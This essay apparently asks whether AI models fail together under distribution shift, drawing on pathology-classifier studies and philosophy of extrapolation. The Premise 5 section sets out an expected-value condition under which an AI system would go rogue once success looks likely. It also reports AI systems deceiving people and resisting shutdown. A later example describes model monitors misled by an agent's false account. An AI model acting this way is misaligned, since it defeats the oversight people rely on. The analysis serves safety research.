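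In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader objects that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other. The world may already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make it likely that they will. Another reader replies that such failures don't need close coordination, and gives the example of China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves. Both points seem right to me to the extent that they concern different things. Vulnerability to a common failure doesn't make it probable, but a shared change in incentives can. Christiano himself comments that his median expectation is that people will avoid catastrophe; his account describes what would happen if they failed to align AI systems with their intentions.

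### Premise 5: Behaviour may depend on what a system could achieve

Christiano describes another way systems could fail together. Some may behave well only because it helps them keep or gain influence. They would stop behaving as intended once they could gain more from a catastrophe than from cooperating.

Carlsmith's framework helps to explain why a harmless test might not reveal this. Whether a system goes rogue depends on how satisfied it is with its permitted options, how much it objects to the rogue methods available, how much it fears a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power on offer. To put invented numbers on this, suppose a system values success at 10, a failed attempt at −5 and the use of forbidden methods at −2, with good behaviour at 0. If its chance of success is p, it will make the attempt when

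10p − 5(1 − p) − 2 > 0,

which means when p is above about 47%. In a harmless test p is close to zero, so the system behaves well. A system that would never make the attempt behaves in exactly the same way, and the test can't tell them apart.

The same problem affects measurements of how systems fail together. Three systems with quite different motives might misbehave only when their chances of success exceed 47%, 55% and 65% respectively. In a harmless test all three behave well, so there are no failures to compare. If a crisis raises every system's chance of success to 70%, all three fail at once.

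This premise applies only to systems that choose actions partly for what they will gain. A tumour classifier doesn't, and, as Carlsmith notes, nobody worries that an image classifier is trying to mislead its testers about how it will generalise. The image-classifier results therefore provide little evidence for or against this kind of failure. Testers can offer a more capable system a fake opportunity to seize power, but this changes the relevant condition only if the system believes the opportunity is real.

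Carlsmith reports that AI systems have already shown a willingness to deceive people and resist being shut down. When he wrote, they mostly did so for understandable reasons, such as completing a task. He had not seen especially worrying cases of systems going rogue in pursuit of strange long-term goals, but he warned that this could change fast. The premise doesn't require strange goals, because an ordinary goal can produce the same pattern if breaking the rules would help achieve it and the system usually has no chance to break them.

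### Does the argument rule out all induction?

Taken strictly, the sceptic's argument seems to rule out learning anything from experience. Every new case differs in some way from every earlier one. If an untested difference were always enough to block an inference, we couldn't conclude that a new bottle of water is safe to drink because earlier bottles were.

Carlsmith makes a version of this reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He thinks much of their concern about machine learning amounts to saying that too many different rules fit any limited set of training data. That is true of every model, including the many that generalise well, so it can't by itself show that a particular model will fail. He also objects that they show only that generalisation will be imperfect, when the question is whether it will be good enough to avoid catastrophe.

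A sceptic can answer that the objection concerns particular conditions that the tests never varied. An untested difference matters only if there is also some reason to think that the models' behaviour depends on it. Hospital benchmarks don't deliberately vary the phase of the moon, for example, but that is no reason to distrust them, because nobody can say how the moon would affect a tumour classifier.

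By that standard, the premises about shocks and opportunities are the strongest. Each identifies something that ordinary tests leave out and explains how it could make systems fail together. The premise about benchmark selection is weaker, because the lack of an agreed answer doesn't change a model's input. It works only if cases people can't label also tend to be ones that models handle differently. That is plausible for models trained on human labels, but it needs its own evidence.

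With this answer, the sceptic doesn't have to reject all induction, but the objection now rests on particular conditions and weakens as researchers find ways to vary them. If several systems kept failing independently through realistic shocks and opportunities that they believed were real, the sceptic would have to name another missing condition or accept the result.

### Forecasts of common failure face the same objection

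Anyone who rejects measurements of independence on these grounds can't rely on measurements of similarity either. The tests in which Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found correlated errors also lacked a common shock and gave the models no incentive to behave differently.

Models that behave alike in tests might well behave differently in a new situation. For example, one system may care about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a value that leads to the same behavior on every test. In a new situation, one might lie while the other reports the lie. Similar models may also have different jobs during a crisis, and so face different opportunities.

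This matters for the layered safeguards that Dung and Mai discuss. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and nobody knows how their failures are related, both could fail anywhere from 0% of the time, if one always works when the other fails, to 10%, if they always fail together. A high correlation in mild tests would normally suggest a rate near the top of that range. A consistent sceptic can't use that correlation to estimate the rate in a crisis, and may not trust the 10% failure rates there either.

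A sceptic can still expect AI systems to fail together, but only because of something like Christiano's shock, which could cause failures even in systems that looked entirely independent in tests.

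## The case for extrapolating causes instead of measured values

On an intermediate view, we shouldn't assume that a correlation found in one set of cases will hold in another, but knowing what caused it can still help us predict whether it will. For example, if two tumour classifiers fail together because both rely on the colour of the stain, we can ask whether a new situation will change that colour. This view draws on philosophers' work on how biologists and economists generalise. That work doesn't discuss AI models failing together, so applying it here is an inference.

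### One case, many rates

Every case belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which class we use. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects all the main accounts of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency.

Suppose two tumour classifiers have failed together on 0.5% of patches at familiar hospitals, 20% at one new hospital and 5% across all hospitals so far. Patches from the next new hospital belong both to the class of all patches, where the rate is 5%, and to the class of patches from new hospitals, where it is 20%. We can't tell from these counts which rate to use. Choosing the narrowest class doesn't help, because that class contains only the new case, for which we have no data.

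The choice of training hospital can matter a great deal. *MorphGen*, a 2025 paper on cancer slides, reports results for classifiers trained on slides from just one of the five Camelyon17 hospitals. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 72.8% when the slides came from one hospital and 53.8% when they came from another.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when somebody predicts many cases at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. That may reassure a hospital with thousands of slides, but the problem remains for a crisis that happens only once.

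Even on the same test, one measured value may not be enough to infer another. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that the average correlation between pairs of models greatly understates how often all of them fail at once. This would happen if a few questions were hard for every model.

So something other than the number has to connect the test to the new situation. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that claims about how likely a language model is to perform well in open-ended use need substantive assumptions about future conversations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that if the nature of a shift is completely unknown, a single AI system's past behaviour places no limit on how strongly it might prefer one decision to another. The system becomes more predictable with more information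 about the shift.

### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel asks how scientists can learn about one population by studying another. The simplest policy is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think it won't. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this policy, oddly, makes extrapolation look better justified when we know less about the two populations, because we can name fewer differences between them.

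We could instead demand evidence that the two populations are alike in the ways that matter, but getting that evidence seems to require knowing how the cause works in the second population. If we already knew that, we wouldn't need to study the first. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

His solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the population they can study. They then compare the two populations only at the steps where an important difference is likely.

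Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould that causes cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and nobody could ethically feed people aflatoxin to test its effect. Researchers instead compared how rats, mice and humans process the poison. The early stage was similar in all three, but at a later stage mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as the livers of exposed rats. The researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing the whole process in a living person.

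It helps to check a late step in the causal process that every earlier influence must pass through. If the cause still produces its usual change there, differences at earlier steps haven't blocked it. Khosrowi (2019) explains this part of Steel's method in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. He also notes that Reiss (2010), in his review of *Across the Boundaries*, questions whether the aflatoxin researchers avoided the extrapolator's circle.

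Khosrowi's own objection matters more for a crisis. People had already been exposed to aflatoxin, so researchers were explaining something that had happened, but economists usually want to predict the effect of a policy that nobody has tried in the new place. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one country. If nobody in another country has received a net, existing data can't show whether people there will hang the nets over their beds or fish with them.

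Researchers can still test parts of the process separately. Khosrowi suggests trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking people how they would use a net, although people may predict their own behaviour badly or have a reason to mislead. These checks can show that the process probably works the same way in the new setting, but not how large its effect will be.

### Two tumour classifiers at a new hospital

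*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that differences in imaging technique give each hospital's slides a characteristic colour. This colour is a spurious feature because it predicts tumour in the training data but not in general. When Gao and colleagues randomly varied the stain colours while training the classifiers, accuracy at a hospital not used in training reached 90.5%, against a previous best of 75.3%. This intervention is much better evidence that colour was causing mistakes than a correlation would be.

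The next step is to check whether the two classifiers share this cause, and in what form. If both learned from hospitals where tumour patches were darker, both will tend to call healthy tissue tumour at a new hospital with darker slides throughout, so they will fail together. If one of them instead learned from hospitals where tumour patches were lighter, both still rely on colour but fail on different patches. The one that learned from lighter tumour patches will tend to miss tumours on the dark slides, while the other raises false alarms on healthy tissue.

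The tester then checks whether conditions at the new hospital activate the cause. Unlabelled slides from that hospital can show whether its colours differ. The tester can recolour old slides to match, run both classifiers on them, and use the old labels to count joint failures. This avoids the circle because it requires the new hospital's colours but not its diagnoses. It also has an advantage over research on animals, because a trained classifier is the same program at both hospitals, while a rat's liver differs from a human's.

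The tester must also consider whether pathologists at the new hospital label tissue differently. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) notes that nobody knows beforehand whether the Camelyon17 hospitals also differ in labelling. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses the changes of hospital as natural experiments and attributes most of the lost accuracy to changes in the images rather than in how images relate to labels.

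Colour is only part of the explanation, however. In *MorphGen*, a standard stain-colour correction raised average accuracy from 62.4% to 73.3%, but the paper's own method, which draws on the shape of the cells, reached 95.4%. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Stain Variation and Color Normalization for Prognostic Predictions in Pathology*, cut a second batch of slides from the same tissue blocks as the first and prepared it in the same laboratory at a different time. A model trained on the first batch failed on the second, and correcting the colours didn't help. A tester who traced only colour would have missed whatever caused that failure.

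So tracing gives a good reason to expect certain joint failures at the new hospital, but the recoloured slides can't give their full rate.

### Two language models and an unfamiliar decision

Suppose two language models from different developers review the actions of an AI agent that runs a city's water supply. During an attack of a kind nobody has seen before, the agent asks permission to cut off water to half the city. Engineers disagree about whether this would help.

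Kim and colleagues found that models' errors were substantially more correlated when the models came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. Choosing reviewers from different developers therefore removes one likely common cause of error, but the two models may still have learned from much of the same text. Both may also have learned from human ratings of their answers to defer to confident official language. Both also read the agent's account of the attack, which is a common cause outside the models.

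The crisis would certainly involve this last cause, because the reviewers know about the attack only through the agent's account. If the account is false, it can mislead both of them, however different their internal workings are. Deference would matter if the request sounded urgent and official. The effects of mistakes in the shared text are harder to trace, because no text describes an unprecedented attack. Each model would have to compare it with earlier attacks, and we don't know whether they would choose the same comparison.

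Testers can examine some of these steps in advance. They can take ordinary requests that engineers agree are bad, rewrite them in urgent official language without changing the facts, and check whether both models start approving the same ones. They can also insert false readings into ordinary reports. Asking the models what they would do in a crisis has the same weakness as asking villagers about bed nets, since a model might predict its own behaviour badly or have a reason to mislead.

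If both models approve the rewritten requests, we have a specific reason to expect them to fail together when a dangerous request arrives in the same language. That is more useful than knowing how often they choose the same wrong answer on an exam. But if they reject the requests, we have ruled out only the causes we thought to test, and an unprecedented attack could easily trigger a different one.

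### How far should a test result change our minds?

A simple calculation shows why low dependence in a mild test can be weak reassurance. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 50% chance that two models share a dormant cause of failure, meaning one that mild tests seldom activate. Low measured dependence has a probability of 0.8 if the cause exists and 0.9 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the cause after a low result is

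(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.47.

High measured dependence has a probability of 0.2 if the cause exists and 0.1 if it doesn't, so after a high result the probability is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.67.

The low result barely changes the estimate, while the high result raises it by 17 points. The cause produces joint failure in a crisis only if the crisis activates it, so the risk of joint failure from this cause is lower than either estimate. If the crisis had a 30% chance of activating the cause, that risk would be about 14% after a low result and 20% after a high one.

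The asymmetry arises because the low result is more likely. The two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the original 50%, so the less likely result moves the estimate further. The asymmetry reverses when low dependence is the less likely result. Suppose testers try to activate the cause, so that low dependence has a probability of only 0.1 if the cause exists. If it doesn't exist, the probability is 0.5, because the models may fail together for other reasons. A low result now reduces the probability of the cause from 50% to 17%, while a high result raises it only to 64%.

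We may learn little from another ordinary test that finds language models often making the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues already found that nearly every pair of models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. A low rate of shared mistakes would be more informative, provided that the test could have revealed the cause of shared failure we are looking for.

### Predictions fixed in advance

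Researchers could test the intermediate view by choosing a suspected common cause of failure and preparing a series of distribution shifts that range from mild to severe. Before running the models, they would write down how often they expect each pair to fail together at each step, because after seeing the results it is easy to think of a cause that fits almost any of them.

For tumour classifiers, the series could begin with slightly recoloured slides, move to extreme colours and end with a different kind of tissue. Suppose two pairs of classifiers have the same κ on familiar slides. The first pair was trained on slides from the same hospitals. The classifiers in the second pair were trained on slides from different hospitals, and the colours that indicated tumour in one training set indicated healthy tissue in the other. Someone extrapolating the measured value would predict the same κ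 for both pairs throughout the series, while someone who had traced the cause would predict that joint failures rise above chance in the first pair and fall below it in the second.

Grading the shifts by size alone wouldn't be enough, because a smaller shift of one kind can raise error about as much as a larger shift of another. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) tests one model on predicting numbers from examples. The model's error rose from 0.23 to 0.79 when the numbers to predict were on ten times the usual scale, and to 0.77 when the range of the inputs was shifted by a factor of only three.

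*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) comes closer to predicting failures in advance by forecasting rare ones. Before training to make failures more predictable, the forecasts underestimated the worst failure probability in 67 of 70 cases. The training also improved forecasts when the type of prompt changed, but it used samples of the new prompts, so the shift was not unforeseen. The forecasts cover failures of single models, not joint failures.

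Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, do predict joint failures on different tasks. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 language models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much two models' answers have in common by compressing them. If C is the length of a text after compression, the distance between answers x and y is

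(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

For example, two answers that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 bytes together have a distance of 50/120, or about 0.42. If they had nothing in common, they would take about 220 bytes together and the distance would be 1. Tieman and Markou also shuffled each answer's bytes and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled versions could explain, leaving differences in how the models order their text.

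They compared this distance with how often pairs gave the same wrong answer, corrected for chance, on ten separate benchmarks. More distant pairs shared fewer failures. After controlling for ability and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and the correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks. Shared failure beyond chance was 0.167 in the closest group of pairs and 0.086 in the most distant group.

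This is encouraging evidence that something about a pair of models persists across tasks, but the relation is weak, since a correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in ranks. Tieman and Markou describe their evidence as observational and don't claim to identify the mechanism behind it. All ten benchmarks had answer keys, and the study didn't test progressively larger shifts, so it doesn't show whether the relation would hold in a crisis.

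### Can anyone trace causes inside a large model?

An obvious objection is that researchers understand too little about large models to trace the causes of their failures. Tieman and Markou compare outputs partly because the internal mechanisms of proprietary models are generally unavailable. Even with access, what researchers learn in one setting may not hold in another. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) uses the arrangement of a model's internal features to predict which topics the model will get wrong. The predictions often work moderately or very well within one language, but they are only weakly related to the model's errors when all languages are pooled, partly because some languages are harder for the model than others.

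A defender can reply that tracing doesn't require fully explaining the model. Researchers could compare rats and humans without following every step inside a human body, and testers can recolour slides or falsify a report without knowing how a model represents either. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, praises Steel's method but suggests some extrapolation may work without it. The accuracy lines are a plausible example, since they held across many mild shifts before anyone could explain them.

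I find the reply convincing as a basis for warning that models will fail together, but not for reassurance that they won't. One well-tested common cause justifies expecting two models to fail together wherever it is active. To expect them to fail independently, we would have to rule out every important common cause, including ones nobody has thought of. Even though Lin and colleagues knew their model had failed, they couldn't find the cause by correcting the colour of slides from the same tissue.

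## Whether mild shifts behave alike

Past shifts can help us predict how models will respond to a new one only if those shifts resemble each other in relevant ways. Re-collected test sets, new hospitals and new camera sites are all considered mild shifts, but models respond to them very differently.

### New hospitals and new cameras

On re-collected test sets, a line relating pairs of networks' agreement rates on the original data to their rates on the new data explains more than 99% of the variation between pairs (R²). Baek and colleagues found that such a line explains only 42.4% at new camera sites and 22.6% at a new hospital. The lines for accuracy were also weak there, explaining 73.8% and 26.3%. How often two networks agree on familiar slides therefore poorly predicts how often they will agree on slides from a new hospital.

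Miller and colleagues report that models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at the new one. The spread remained when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs, and also when they started from models pretrained on ImageNet. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures, reduced the spread a lot but didn't remove it.

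They also suspected that patches from one hospital look so alike that even a huge test set contains few distinct cases. They tested this idea by making many altered copies of a small set of CIFAR-10 pictures. Filling the test set with near-copies spread out the shifted accuracies much more than filling the training set with them. Part of the scatter between hospitals may therefore be due to chance. A crisis could have the same problem, since a hundred alarms set off by one attack are closer to one independent case than to a hundred.

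On the camera-trap photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from models trained from scratch. The line for the 66 pretrained models fits fairly well (R² = 0.881), but the line for the 63 trained from scratch fits poorly (R² = 0.536). Baek and colleagues pooled the two groups, which may explain some of the scatter in their results. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on ImageNet helps when a camera points in an unfamiliar direction, because ImageNet shows things from many viewpoints. It would help less with satellite pictures, which are all taken from directly above, and there the pretrained models did stay on the same line as the others. If the conjecture is right, the trend depends on whether a model's earlier training happened to cover whatever changed.

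Error dependence may differ between these shifts too. Suppose two networks each have 75% accuracy on photographs from familiar camera sites and agree on 75% of them. These figures imply that the networks fail together on at least 12.5% of the photographs, twice the chance rate of 6.25%. The fitted lines from Baek and colleagues then predict 67% accuracy and 57% agreement at new sites, so the networks would fail together on at least 12%, against a chance rate of 11%. Their errors must therefore have been correlated before the shift but could be almost independent after it. On ImageNetV2, by contrast, the same kind of calculation put joint failure at no less than twice the chance rate. The camera lines fit too poorly to trust the exact figures, but they don't support the idea that dependence survives every mild shift equally well.

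The size of a shift also doesn't determine how models respond. Miller and colleagues added two kinds of random noise, of similar strength, to CIFAR-10 pictures. When the noise varied independently from pixel to pixel, the linear fit between models' accuracy on the original pictures and their accuracy on the noisy ones was poor (R² = 0.44). The fit was much better (R² = 0.93) when the noise had the same covariance as the pictures, meaning that pixels varied together as they do in real images.

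They had predicted this difference from a simplified mathematical model. It represents two classes as overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions, each with spread σ. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, then moves their centres by an amount β in a random direction. For any classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary, Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

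|probit(new accuracy) − (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

If d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, and γ = σ = 1, a classifier's accuracy should drop from 84% to about 76%, and there is a 95% chance that the random movement changes this result by less than 0.2 points. The random movement's effect is small because, with so many dimensions, a random direction almost never lines up with the one the classifier uses.

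The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. An adversary who knows the classifier can pick the worst direction, and a shift of the same size then cuts accuracy to 58%. That shift also lowers the accuracy of any other classifier that weighs its inputs similarly. Miller and colleagues note that the relation between old and new accuracy can become highly non-linear when an adversary chooses the shift, so even in this simple setting, the linear relation is guaranteed only for accidental shifts.

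### When better models do worse

A scattered plot gives no forecast, but a falling line is worse for anyone relying on past trends, because the models that look best on familiar data do worst on the new data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern in the tumour slides. ("ID" and "OOD" stand for in distribution and out of distribution.)

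The researchers began with ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random starting values. For each network, the researchers retrained only the final layer, using ten random seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For most of the ten networks, longer retraining raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals but lowered it at the new one.

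The differences at the familiar hospitals were small, so the trend was hard to see. To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained sets of 24 final layers together and minimised

classification loss + 10 × similarity.

The similarity term adds up how closely each pair of layers in the set matches in sensitivity to the same features, so minimising it pushes the layers towards different features. Among these models the falling trend became obvious. Often, better performance at the old hospitals also helped at the new one up to some point, after which further improvement hurt.

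In an earlier and much larger study, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models on many datasets and found four patterns, but never one in which accuracy on shifted data fell as accuracy on the original data rose. Teney and colleagues reproduce the four patterns and add this fifth.

| Pattern across models | Example | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Clip art to sketches | The shift is mild |
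| Vertical line | Sketches to photographs | Models that do equally well on the old data rely on different features |
| No clear trend | One camera trap to another | The same, on a task where models also differ on the old data |
| Falling line (added by Teney and colleagues) | Tumour slides from a new hospital | Features that help on the old data mislead on the new data |
| Low horizontal line | Infographics to quick drawings | The shift is so severe that no model does well |

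Teney and colleagues attribute earlier studies' failure to find the falling line to a narrow choice of models. Researchers usually vary the architecture, but different architectures can share the same tendencies, and researchers often train every model for the same long time. When Teney and colleagues plotted only their own models with ten passes of training, combining all ten starting networks, the falling trends gave way to a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

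That demonstration is convincing for the tumour slides, but it doesn't show that every straight line in the literature is an artefact. Miller and colleagues also varied training time and still found models moving along their lines on several shifts. Teney and colleagues looked at five more datasets and found inverse correlations in four. One of them uses abstracts of scientific papers from different periods, which is a natural shift. Another, Waterbirds, is artificial. Its designers put birds on backgrounds that matched the species in training and reversed the match in the test, so a trade-off there is unsurprising. The researchers were also looking for examples, so four out of five doesn't estimate how often the pattern occurs, and they say the frequency is difficult to estimate.

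They arrange the patterns by the size of the shift, from a rising line at the mild end to a low horizontal line at the severe end. They call the ordering informal, and so far it has little predictive use because there is no agreed way to measure a shift's size before running the models. The change of hospital ranks as fairly severe, even though a pathologist would do the same job at both hospitals. They conclude that one can't know beforehand where a task falls on this scale, which is a practical form of Hájek's reference class problem.

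Other benchmarks also suggest that mild shifts differ from one another. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates two kinds of distribution shift. Roughly, new data can contain features that the old data lacked, or can connect familiar features with the labels differently. It finds that training methods have strengths on one kind and limitations on the other. *ODP-Bench* compares methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data, including methods that use agreement between models. Most of them do well on artificial corruptions such as fog but generally fail on natural shifts. Their success on corruptions would therefore have been a poor guide to their success on natural shifts, although both kinds of shift are mild.

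### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut working

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that ordinary training, when carefully implemented, matched the best results of training methods designed to avoid spurious features. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training data. The paper introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets in which the source of the data changes, and used it to compare nine algorithms under the same conditions.

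Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that spurious features can seem not to matter because most of the benchmarks contain no shift that would make those features harmful. If so, a model that relies on a shortcut will keep doing well on them, and nobody will learn that it was using one.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model could score well by detecting tubes, but it would miss the patients who still need a diagnosis.

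To see when a test would reveal this, suppose that half of all X-rays show a collapsed lung. One model looks only for tubes and is right on 90% of X-rays at the training hospital. Another examines the lung itself and is right on 80% at any hospital. At a second hospital, the tube reader's accuracy falls to 85%, but it is still more accurate than the lung reader. At a third hospital, doctors take the X-rays before treatment, so no tubes appear. The tube reader calls every lung healthy and is right half the time, while the lung reader is still right 80% of the time.

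Only the third hospital exposes the shortcut. An earlier paper on the same idea, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a general condition for exposing one. Either the correlation between the spurious feature and the label must reverse on the new data, or the feature's signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on such features, and show that accuracy-on-the-line disappears when those conditions hold.

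They then audited leading datasets, drawn from DomainBed and WILDS according to Stanford HAI, and found that most still showed accuracy-on-the-line. They call these datasets misspecified, meaning unsuitable for testing whether a model can do without its shortcuts. Such a dataset can still be a good guide to how models will perform on next year's satellite pictures, if the shortcuts still work then. The term fits better when the goal is to predict how models will perform in a crisis, because a crisis may well break connections that have always held.

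A harmful change in a spurious feature removes the line, but a missing line doesn't prove that a spurious feature was responsible. The noise added to CIFAR-10 and filling a test set with near-copies also weakened the line. Stanford HAI reports the recommendation that researchers favour benchmarks without a line. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but if everybody did it, the resulting collection would over-represent failures, just as the present one may over-represent successes. We couldn't use either collection to estimate how common harmful shifts are.

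It may be better to base tests on events that researchers don't control. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the usual connections in the data. Suppose a hospital normally uses portable X-ray machines only for its sickest patients, and a classifier learns to treat the look of a portable X-ray as a sign of disease. If the hospital starts using portable machines for everyone to prevent infection, that shortcut stops working.

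Testing models on the start of a past pandemic comes closer than any other proposal for mild-shift testing to the situations people worry about. Researchers could train several models on data from before the pandemic, run them on cases from its first weeks, and count joint failures once doctors had settled the diagnoses. They would have to exclude models whose training data included the pandemic, which rules out many current ones. Even ten thousand X-rays from one pandemic cover only one sudden change, so researchers would learn much more about how models fail together under such changes by studying five or six events than by adding any number of X-rays from a single event.

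### Failures hidden inside an average

Models that are more accurate on familiar data can also be more accurate on a shifted dataset overall, yet do worse on many of the cases in it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called OODSelect for finding these cases.

1. Train a large number of varied models on the same data, up to 4,200 for one dataset, and measure each model's accuracy in distribution.
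2. Run every model on every shifted example and record whether its answer is right.
3. Choose how many examples, S, to select. Give each example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjust the weights gradually to make the correlation between accuracy in distribution and accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible.
4. Test the selection on models that played no part in choosing it.

In symbols, the third step minimises

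correlation + λ(S − total weight)²,

where λ controls how strongly the method insists on selecting S examples. Repeating the process with larger values of S shows how many examples the selection can include before the correlation stops being clearly negative, which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues define as below −0.3.

| Shifted data | Examples | Largest selection with a negative correlation | Share | Models |
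|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camera-trap photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

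The chest X-rays gave the most striking result. Models' accuracy before and after the shift had a correlation of 0.86 across the whole set but −0.60 on about three quarters of the images. In that subset, the models that did better in distribution tended to do worse after the shift.

Most of a dataset can show one trend while the whole shows the opposite, because a large gain on a small group can outweigh a small loss on a larger one. Suppose a weaker model scores 70% on the selected 77% of pictures and 60% on the rest, while a stronger model scores 68% and 80%. The stronger model then wins overall by about 71% to 68%. A correlation of −0.60 gives the direction of the trend and how tightly models follow it, but not the size of the difference, so the stronger models might be only slightly worse on the selected pictures.

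The camera-trap pictures the method selects include bobcats partly hidden from view and scenes taken in infrared. It leaves out pictures that look like the training data, such as a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight. If a crisis consisted mainly of pictures like the selected ones, choosing the model with the best average score would be a mistake.

The overall trends on these datasets were weaker than the nearly perfect lines of the re-collected test sets, though. A correlation of 0.86 corresponds to an R² of 0.74, which Baek and colleagues would class as weak, and for PACS the figure is only 0.66. We therefore can't infer much from these results about how much of ImageNetV2, for example, would behave this way. But Teney and colleagues do mention a subset related to CIFAR-10, found by another group, on which better classifiers do worse, so such subsets can exist even when the overall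 trend is strong.

### Could the search have created the result?

Anyone who searches through enough subsets can find odd ones by chance. If 1,800 people sat a long exam, someone could afterwards pick out questions on which the best students just happened to do badly. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran several checks to guard against this.

Most importantly, they measured the final correlations on held-out models. They also made the selection with some families of architecture and checked it on different ones, such as ResNets and vision transformers. The negative correlation changed in strength but didn't go away. In the exam analogy, the best students at another school would also struggle with the chosen questions, which wouldn't happen by chance alone.

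The paper also compares OODSelect's selections with simpler ones of the same size. Random selections kept a strong positive correlation, so shrinking the dataset didn't cause the inversion. Selecting the most frequently misclassified examples gave a correlation near zero, so OODSelect wasn't just collecting the hardest cases. Selecting the pictures least like the training data, according to the image model CLIP, often gave a positive correlation and never found the groups where the correlation was inverted. OODSelect's selections of different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance, even though the method made each one separately.

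The checks used new models but the same pictures that the search had chosen. To show that the search had found a kind of picture, the researchers would still need to describe that kind and collect new examples. They tried using AI models to write the descriptions, but the results were inconsistent. Medical records for the X-rays showed that the selected patients differed from the rest in sex, race and some clinical features. One condition affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected patients and 61% of the full set. That difference is real, but too small for a doctor to use to identify which new patients are at risk.

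The checks could also miss wrong labels. On a yes-or-no question, a model that would be right 90% of the time scores only 10% on mislabelled pictures, and a worse model scores higher. Held-out models would follow the same pattern. The comparison with the most misclassified examples doesn't fully rule this out, because a selection could mix some mislabelled pictures with ordinary ones.

Another result in the same study makes wrong labels a less likely explanation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested models that connect images with language, without training specific to these tasks. For these models, the correlations on the selected pictures stayed positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 0.94 on the X-rays and 1.00 on the tumour slides. If wrong labels were driving the pattern, better models of this type should also have received lower scores. The researchers warn against concluding that these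 models are robust. The pictures may all be equally unlike the models' training data, or they may all have been included in it, since many of the datasets are public. If they were included, the models could have learned the wrong labels too.

Still, the contrast fits the view that models fail because of what they learn from a particular training set. If so, the training set would be a common cause of failure, which would be a reason to want at least one model trained on different data.

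### Strong models can be wrong together

Most of these studies measure only accuracy, and how often models fail together can vary widely whether the accuracy line rises or falls.

At the hospital that takes X-rays before treatment, two tube readers from different developers would both miss every collapsed lung, so they would fail together on half of all patients. Two lung readers with 80% accuracy and independent errors would fail together on only 4%. Someone who chose the two most accurate models at the training hospital would have chosen the tube readers.

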